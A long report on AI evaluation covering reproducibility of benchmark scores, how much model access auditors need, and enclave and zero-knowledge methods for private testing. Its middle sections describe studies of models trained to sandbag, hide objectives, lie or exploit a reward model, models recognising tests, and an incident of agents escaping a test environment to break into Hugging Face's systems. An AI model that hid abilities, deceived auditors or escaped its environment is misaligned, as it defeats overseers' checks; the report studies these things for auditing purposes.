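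In the first sum, rounding drops the 0.1 because it is so small beside 10^20. A language model does a vast number of additions for each token, and the order of some of them depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes with other customers' traffic. If two possible tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher.

Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order no longer depended on traffic, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate timing test, the change made a batch of 1,000 requests take 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version. That might be too much for a service with millions of customers, but a developer could easily accept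 it for the runs behind a safety claim. An outsider with the same model, hardware and software could then compare the answers word for word, which is a much stricter check than comparing two percentages.

The Feynman experiment measured wording rather than accuracy, and 80 different biographies could all be correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size and the number and type of processors can change a model's answers. It also found that in models that reason at length, small early differences can lead to different chains of reasoning and eventually affect accuracy.

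On a short test, the effect of a deliberate change can be hard to tell from the variation between identical runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same, so the test was too small to show whether the prompt mattered.

### One model on several hosts

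An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the same model. Many evaluators instead pay a hosting company to run it, and hosts do not all run it equally well, which can make results harder to reproduce.

Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the host and averaging four runs. It found differences between hosts for every model, and traced many of them to ordinary faults:

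- Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy.
- Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they reached the token limit.
- Some had a lower token limit than they advertised.
- Amazon's Bedrock service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that an intermediary was supposed to pass on, so one model performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. This exaggerates the score gaps compared with its usual practice of retrying until nearly all the errors are gone. But an outsider with less time or money might well do the same and conclude that the developer had inflated its score. Hosts also served newer models noticeably worse, and evaluators most want to test those models quickly.

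Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services, found similar differences in August 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes how the company ran the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition, 32 times on each host. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, by the newsletter writer ndurner, reports that the company's figures put Amazon's service 10% below the leading host on that test and 6.3 points below on GPQA-Diamond. Later results were better, which suggests that much of the gap came from fixable faults.

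The conversation format probably caused some of the trouble. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a host can cause cascading errors if it does not convert requests into the format used in training. To guard against this, an evaluator can first use the chosen host to run a public test with a known score. The developer's service is useful for comparison, but evaluators may not want to send it private questions.

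### Right once and right every time

Most published scores average one attempt per question, so they do not show whether a model fails the same few questions every time or different ones at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which makes some of the models they tested.

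The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants that might rename a person or rearrange a picture. The team put every question to 18 models six times, without tools. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, were all correct is:

P = c × (c − 1) × (c − 2) × (c − 3) / (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)

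They multiplied P across the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 attempts were correct. If a model gets three of the questions right all six times and the fourth right five times, its single-try accuracy is 23 out of 24, or 96%. But P for the fourth question is 120/360, so the family's consistency score is 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 86% on consistency, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%. Small differences between models on single attempts were also larger on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

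Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

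Questions that a model always gets wrong are a problem for replication rather than repetition. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they made 78 of their 89 errors on it. Two competent assessors who each wrote one of these variants could have reached opposite conclusions about whether models can do the task, and rerunning their own questions would not have shown them why.

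Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already made at least one model fail, so 86% is not an estimate of how consistent these models are in everyday use. Most of the models they used to choose the questions were older than the ones they tested, which makes the selection less unfair to any one company. They have published only 112 of the 544 questions, to keep the rest out of training data, so outsiders can reproduce only part of the result. However, the models rank almost the same on the public questions as on the full set.

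Whether consistency matters depends on the claim being assessed. A safeguard against a dangerous request has to work every time, so a 97% average could hide a serious weakness. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, one success in many attempts matters more than the average.

### What developers and test designers report

Outsiders often lack the details to work out which of these explanations applies. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of 24 AI benchmarks, found that most did not report statistical significance or make their results easy to replicate. The newest evidence suggests that individual results are still poorly reported. In 2026, Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing for nearly all the results they examined. They add that technical reports present scores without showing what is missing. A reader who does not know that token limits matter has no reason to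 notice that a report omits one.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours. The reported hallucination rate, meaning how often the model made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate.

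Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% could be due to chance. With 200 questions, the margin of error on that 2.2-point difference would be about 3.4 points, so chance could explain it. With 2,000, the margin would be about 1.1 points, and the difference would probably need another explanation.

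Another score in the same announcement, that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Epoch AI keeps 41 of those problems private, and the three scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on them. The margin of error on a single score near 83% is about 11 points, so two runs could easily differ this much by chance.

The changes can still do harm, because a company with several noisy scores can publish whichever one makes its product look best. The Stanford researchers suspected that OpenAI had rerun tests under different conditions to get higher scores. The evidence is mixed, since some changes favoured Anthropic's models and OpenAI reversed others. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal but that companies should explain what changed in the assessment when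 they revise a score. This explanation would take a sentence or two per score.

### What a duty to disclose could fix

A law could help most by requiring developers to publish the test conditions with each score. Outsiders could then explain many disagreements between scores without rerunning anything. In the o3-mini case, Epoch AI had to guess at the reasons for a 21-point gap. But disclosure alone would not always let outsiders run the same test, because a developer can describe a private scaffold without sharing it.

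Disclosure can make the chance variation between runs measurable, though it cannot remove it. The developer would have to report how many times it ran the test and the result for each question. The duty should cover every completed run, including unpublished ones, because otherwise a lucky run looks the same as a typical one. Developers could also use the slower, repeatable way of running a model for any score that a safety decision depends on.

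A different model is the hardest cause to deal with. A duty to name the exact version would at least warn outsiders when they are testing a different one. Forlini recalls that in 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted its Llama 4 model's scores by using an internal version, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. A false statement about the version is difficult to catch without proof of which model produced the answers. Even when the statement is true, a rerun is possible only if the developer has archived that version. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so an exact rerun on the right model could still misrepresent how it behaves in ordinary use.

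## Experiments on how much access an assessor needs

Whether an AI model's internals need to be accessible depends on what the assessor is trying to find out. In controlled experiments, access to the internals barely helped with measuring unequal treatment of two groups, but helped a lot with catching falsified answers. Searches for behaviour that a model hides have given mixed results.

### The case against black-box audits

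Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box access, largely because it limits how an auditor can search for failures. An auditor with only black-box access has to guess which inputs to try, while one with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output, and keep making the changes that push the model towards failure. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models at the time were found by running this search on an open model, then trying the results on the closed one.

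A black-box test can reveal a fault by triggering it, but a run of good answers does not show that the fault is absent. For example, an auditor who can only talk to a chatbot can show that it did not pander to users' politics in the conversations tested, but not that it never does. Finding nothing in the model's activations that separated conservative users from liberal ones would be much better evidence, because a model cannot tailor its answers to a difference it does not represent.

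Fine-tuning access also matters because safety training can suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. An auditor who cannot fine-tune the model may miss that ability.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum but also gives two reasons to value it for its own sake: the same test works on any kind of system, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The second reason holds only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

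Casper and colleagues drew mainly on studies of individual techniques. Later researchers tested the claim more directly by giving auditors different levels of access and comparing how well they did.

### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues considered not only access but also the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power it can use to analyse the answers. If either can replace access, an auditor and a developer can negotiate how much of each the auditor gets.

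Their simulated auditor is a *probe*, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and estimates the answer to the audit question. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a question whose true answer the researchers know, such as the size of a model's fairness gap, and a measure of how close the auditor gets.
2. Lay out a grid of resources. Access starts with the model's answer alone, then adds the raw score or word probabilities behind it, then the *hidden layers*, the stages of calculation between input and output. The layer nearest the output comes first. The other two axes are the number of queries and the size of the probe.
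3. Train a probe at every point on the grid with only the resources available there, and test it on examples it has not seen.
4. Join the points with equal scores, as contour lines on a map join places of equal height.

These lines are *level curves*, which connect combinations of access and queries that produce equally good audits. If an auditor with full access and 100 queries does as well as one with 1,000 queries and no view of the internals, both points lie on the same curve, and 900 extra queries can replace the access. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

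The researchers ran each combination 64 times, varying the data and the probe's starting values, and applied the method to three tasks.

### Measuring a fairness gap

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data. The probe had to estimate each classifier's demographic parity gap using 4 to 100 queries, split evenly between the two groups.

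More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. The auditor's main problem is sampling error. Take the hiring tool from earlier, with its gap of 0.09 and a limit of 0.05, and suppose that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The margin of error depends on the number of applications per group:

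100 applications: 1.96 × 0.2 × √(2 / 50) = 0.078

2,000 applications: 1.96 × 0.2 × √(2 / 1,000) = 0.018

With 100 applications, the true gap could be from about 0.01 to 0.17, so the auditor cannot say whether the tool breaks the limit. With 2,000 applications, the range is about 0.07 to 0.11, so the tool fails. Seeing the tool's internals would do little to narrow either range, although it might help explain why women score lower.

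### Catching falsified answers

A vendor that can recognise the auditor's requests might cheat. When the auditor submits a woman's application that the hiring tool would reject, the vendor could send back the result for a similar application that the tool accepts.

Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found the closest input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence, and presented that input's result as the answer to the original query. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

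With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle hidden layer added almost nothing. The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, so a mismatch with the submitted application shows up there. With this additional access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per classifier.

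Even with those gains, the average across all query numbers and probe sizes was only about 0.69, so even full access did not make detection reliable in general. How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the vendor cheats. In another version, the researchers chose the nearest input with the opposite answer, regardless of confidence. These inputs had raw scores close to zero, so an auditor could catch nearly all of them using the raw score alone.

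The experiment assumes that the auditor must rely on the vendor to run the tool. An auditor who runs the tool directly, on their own inputs, does not need activations to tell whether someone swapped the application. The result therefore supports giving auditors control over the run at least as much as it supports showing them hidden layers. A vendor that falsifies answers could also try to falsify activations, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder to do consistently.

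### Detecting lies

The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a user asked whether a simple statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

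These are the average AUROC scores for the largest probes across the four models:

| What the auditor sees | 100 labelled transcripts | 3,000 labelled transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer accounted for most of the improvement. On average, an auditor with access to that layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

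The number of extra transcripts needed to make up for a missing hidden layer varied greatly between models. On Mistral's model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave a score of 0.883, and 180 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.884, so the layer replaced about 2,800 transcripts. On Google's Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers matched 100 with one. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts could not make up for the missing layer. A regulator that set access rules after testing only one of these models could easily require too much or too little access to the others.

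The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new tests, models changed their answer to a multiple-choice question when the user announced a harmful purpose, and the probes for Llama and Mistral scored just below 0.5. On this kind of lie, adding hidden layers made the probes worse than using word probabilities alone. More training data also often made the probes worse across the new kinds of lies.

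Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which affects the activations even though the probes do not receive the system prompt as input. Models that deceive on their own initiative have no such instruction. The 0.99 figure and the estimated value of hidden-layer access relative to transcripts are therefore poor guides to how well an auditor would detect the lies that matter.

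### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, people try to find a flaw planted in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit biases in the *reward model*, the automated system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the language model without knowing its objective.

According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send requests to the model did not.

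This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but four teams is a very small sample. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show which made the difference. Training data is a form of outside-the-box access, and a team can search it for odd documents without understanding the weights.

A follow-up by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates them better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes a model's activations in words. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a short text, and another learns to rebuild the activation from that text. A better reconstruction means the text captured more of the activation's content.

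The researchers gave the tool to AI agents to investigate the model from the 2025 game. These agents found the cause of its misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools, and could do so without the training data. Internal access can therefore be enough for this model. But building the tool involves training two modified copies of the model, which requires far more access than being able to read a few activations.

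The tool's descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they can also include false details. For a passage about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check the tool's claims by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. An outsider with only the weights might have suspected the same thing but could not have confirmed it by finding the training examples.

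### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

An experiment on one model with one secret is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

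With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best results came from three black-box tools that used a helper model to write many varied prompts:

- The agent gave the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format (58.0%).
- It had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%).
- It wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue (51.6%).

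White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on the models most strongly trained not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One white-box tool, which alters activations to make a model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent spent time on these false admissions.

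This is evidence against a simple rule that more access produces a better audit, but it does not show that the internals held no useful information. For a model that was supposed to hard-code the answers to programming tests, one tool pointed to features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept asking general coding questions. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might have investigated those features.

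The winning tools also need more than a normal chat window, because the auditor must be able to send text outside the chat format and write the start of the model's reply. A law that granted "black-box access" without mentioning these functions could leave out the cheapest and most useful part of that access.

The benchmark probably also favours some tools. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and raw text completion worked best on those models, perhaps because it resembles their training. On the hardest group, which learned from example conversations and were trained most strongly not to confess, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The rule that allows ten guesses is also generous, since a real auditor who reported ten possible faults, nine of them false, would not help a regulator much.

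A different white-box method recovered planted objectives more consistently. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models (2026)* compared two open models with a panel of reference models and looked for internal features that the panel could not account for. In all six runs, the feature for the planted objective, such as promoting a fictional dessert, ranked first. But the ranking compared conversations that brought out the objective with conversations that did not, so an auditor who did not already suspect the objective would first have to find conversations that brought it out.

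### Models that hide their abilities

A model that performs below its ability in a test is *sandbagging*, and it could pass a dangerous-capability evaluation it should fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect this. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team had to identify those two.

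In the first phase, the auditing team had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. The activation-based detectors correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged harmless ones, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

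The team then had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Part of this small gain may have come from the extra time rather than the extra access, and with one team and five models, the difference could be due to chance.

Fine-tuning was much more useful for measuring what the models could do. Training on one correct example from a test brought both sandbagging models up to their full ability on that test, although the team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. Training sometimes also improved the harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. An auditor deciding whether a model is dangerous needs the higher score, but may not need to know whether the model was holding back.

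Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging could be harder to undo, because their models underperformed by following a simple trained rule rather than pursuing a goal of their own. Their results are still good evidence for Casper and colleagues' claim that an auditor should be able to fine-tune the model, at least when a developer cites a low score as proof of safety.

### How far the results carry

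Researchers deliberately trained the hidden behaviours in these experiments into the models, and such training may leave a clearer trace than a flaw that emerges gradually. The lie-detection task, the 56-model benchmark and the sandbagging game all include Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, so these studies are less independent than they look. The fairness and falsification tasks used classifiers far smaller than any commercial language model.

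Goyal and colleagues also describe their scores as lower bounds, because a better method might get more out of the same resources. Such a method could widen or close the gap between black-box and white-box auditors. Their contour maps, however, slightly overstate performance because each point is the best of 64 runs on the test data. For the text-only auditor of Mistral's model, the best run scored 0.81 and the average was 0.78. Their largest probe had about 200,000 parameters, so the finding that computing power matters little for some tasks may not apply to a well-funded auditor running thousands of AI agents.

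Developers have used internal access to audit frontier models, mostly their own. According to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)*, researchers used the activation-describing tool while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned, which a transcript cannot reveal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders (2026)* notes that in several related studies, white-box access helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript was enough to settle the question.

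No law yet gives private assessors a routine right to inspect activations or fine-tune a model. The EU's notified bodies, for example, can access a model's parameters only as a last resort.

### Trade secrets and copying

Besides trade secrets and privacy, developers worry that anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google wrote that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Goyal and colleagues found something close to it for fairness gaps, but "always" is too strong, because their auditor could not detect falsified results from the yes-or-no answers alone.

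The fear of copying is well founded when a developer shares a model's weights, but black-box access also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues cite studies in which people used ordinary requests to work out details of a model's design, extract training data and train rival models on its answers. The risk of deeper access should therefore be compared with the risk that a developer already accepts from its customers.

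That extra risk depends on what the assessor receives. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small portion of the weights would be fairly safe, but that some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides.

The lie-detection results suggest a compromise in which a developer supplies compressed data from the model's hidden layers without handing over the weights. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer over the reply and compressed it from between 5,120 and 8,192 numbers to 256 before giving it to their probe. An assessor who received only the compressed data would need some assurance that it came from the right model.

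### Which questions need internal access

| Audit question | Access the experiments support |
| --- | --- |
| Does the system treat two groups differently? | Black-box access and enough queries |
| Does the model have a fault that shows in its answers? | Black-box access, with control over the raw text the model receives |
| Are the answers sent to the auditor genuine? | Control over the run or, failing that, raw scores and hidden layers |
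| What can the model do at its best? | Permission to fine-tune it |
| Is the model hiding an objective? | Weights and, if possible, training data |
| Is the model lying when the text does not give it away? | Hidden layers, though current detectors do not transfer well to new kinds of lies |

Casper and colleagues are right that black-box access is insufficient for several of these questions, but an auditor who only measures a hiring tool's fairness gap has little use for its weights. A legal right to inspect the internals would be most valuable where an assessor must judge whether a frontier model is safe, as the FRONTIER Act would require. That right would not yet guarantee a reliable answer about whether a model is hiding something or lying. An assessor who finds nothing should report which methods it tried and how often those methods find flaws that researchers have planted.

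## Ways to give access while protecting the model

A developer can let outsiders test a model without giving them its weights, but this requires trusting the developer, a chip maker or a mathematical proof. In 2026, two outside organisations tested a commercial Google model inside encrypted hardware designed to hide the weights from the testers and the test questions from Google. Proofs require the least trust, but the largest model in the latest work on them had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

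### A research interface with extra permissions

The simplest arrangement leaves the model on the developer's servers. The assessor sends requests over the internet, as a customer would, but from an account with extra permissions. The account might let the assessor switch off the safety filters, write the opening of the model's reply, see word probabilities or fine-tune a copy that the developer keeps. The developer can grant only the permissions that an audit question needs, limit the number of requests and close the account afterwards.

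The assessor takes most of the risk, because the developer's computers receive every question in readable form and the assessor has to trust the developer about which model is answering. Assessors usually rely on contracts and promises not to log requests, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that questions could still leak into training data by accident. They cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

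Giving the assessor the weights would keep the test questions secret from the developer, but the developer would have to trust the assessor not to copy or lose the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to keep its test secret.

### Review on the developer's premises

An assessor can also work at the developer's offices, reading files and running tests on the company's machines, while the developer controls what leaves the building, as the Illinois act allows. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive even for that group. The auditor would then need some way to check the summary, because it could not otherwise tell whether something had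 been left out.

On-site review lets an assessor examine internal records and interview staff, which is not possible through a research interface. Companies seem increasingly willing to allow on-site review. According to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

But an assessor who works on site may still see little. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, so readers have to trust both the researchers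 and OpenAI's choice of what to remove.

### A private test on a private model

A *secure enclave* is a sealed environment inside a computer. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces an *attestation*, which is a hash of the software the enclave is running, signed with a secret key the chip holds from its manufacturer.

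Trask and colleagues use an enclave to run a test that neither side fully reveals to the other:

1. The developer and the assessor agree on the enclave's software, and one of them rents the enclave. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. Each of them requests an attestation and checks that the signature is genuine and recent and that the hash matches the agreed software.
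3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the assessor sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. Once both have approved the code for the test, the enclave runs it and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.
5. The enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary memory key.

An attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. The code that runs the model could also send the assessor's questions to the developer. The assessor therefore wants to read that code, but it may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. A hidden line could multiply two tables of numbers, for example, but could not open a network connection.

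Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and to assume that it will not collude with the cloud company that owns the computer and that nobody has broken the chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) cites several successful attacks on enclaves, including some that infer secrets from side effects of the computation. Attestations help here too, because the parties can refuse to use an enclave whose software has a known weakness.

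### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, Anthropic and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute tried the method with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops PySyft, a program for working with data that its owner does not share. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

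Schnabl and colleagues then built a prototype for a larger open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. The enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run language models, so it was very slow:

| | Enclave, ordinary processor | GPU, no enclave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
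| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as running it on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave, so most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU. They also stored the enclave model's weights at lower precision to save memory, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy.

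Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version on them to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5% extra computing from Nvidia, which makes the chips. Neither team measured the cost of a full evaluation in a GPU enclave.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that outsiders had tested one of Google's smaller commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave. The nonprofit AVERI used unreleased safety prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. These prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,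 frontier-class AI model*, neither assessor could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

That second guarantee was weaker than intended. Rewriting Google's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect and that the approved list did not cover. Google also owned the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore had to trust Google at several points, even though it was trying to keep its questions from Google. Using a different cloud company and an independent attestation service would have reduced that dependence, but AVERI would still have had to trust the code it could not inspect.

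Trask and colleagues published no scores, costs or running times from the pilot. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Model size will be another bottleneck. The pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these GPUs for its weights alone, and the connections between them would also need encryption. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, which could help standardise some of this work.

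### Proving a score without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers they used. For an AI evaluation, the secret numbers are the weights. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a protocol for language models:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer publishes a *commitment*, a code that locks in the weights without revealing them.
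3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it on those texts.
5. The auditor checks the proof, which takes less than half a second and does not require access to the model.

The auditor sends the texts only after the commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The parties have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it, not a chip manufacturer or cloud company. But the developer sees the test texts, so the auditor should write new ones for the next model. An enclave is better for dangerous questions or ones that are expensive to write.

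For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer does that only once per model. At 13 billion parameters, a proof takes 131 seconds. If the developer proved 200 such texts one at a time, that would take over seven hours:

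200 × 131 seconds = 26,200 seconds ≈ 7.3 hours

Liang and colleagues added up the times for separate operations on synthetic data, so a complete evaluation could take longer. Longer texts would also be disproportionately slow because the work in the most computationally demanding step grows with the square of the text's length. A text ten times as long would need about a hundred times as much work at that step.

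The method is more realistic for small systems than for frontier models. Liang and colleagues' protocol can also measure a gap between two groups, which would be useful if the hiring tool were built on a small language model. Once the vendor had committed to the weights, it could not return one applicant's result as another's, so the auditor could rely on the scores without seeing any hidden layers.

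### Is this the model that customers use?

A vendor could pass an audit with a safe model and then sell a different one. Neither a secure enclave nor a cryptographic proof prevents this, because each shows only which model was tested.

A hash of the weights can link the audited model to the one customers use, provided the hash is also checked during use. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the audit enclave publishes a signed record containing the result and the hashes of the model and the test. Customers then use the model through another enclave, which starts only if the weights match that record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the audited model. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) instead proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof and the hash to each answer. At the speeds Liang and colleagues report, this would add most of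 a minute to a short answer even from a small model, so it is more practical for random spot checks.

The hash of a model's weights changes completely if a company stores them less precisely to save memory, even if the model's behaviour barely changes. Schnabl and colleagues handle this by converting the weights inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the two versions. The statement proves that the smaller model was made from the original, but not that it behaves the same way.

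A matching hash also does not verify the system prompt, filters or tools around the model, so the company should include them in what the enclave signs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes the versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. Even then, customers who do not use the enclave get no assurance, and an unreleased model inside the company may never appear in any record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove that a test ran on the relevant model and that a developer ran certain tests at regular intervals during training.

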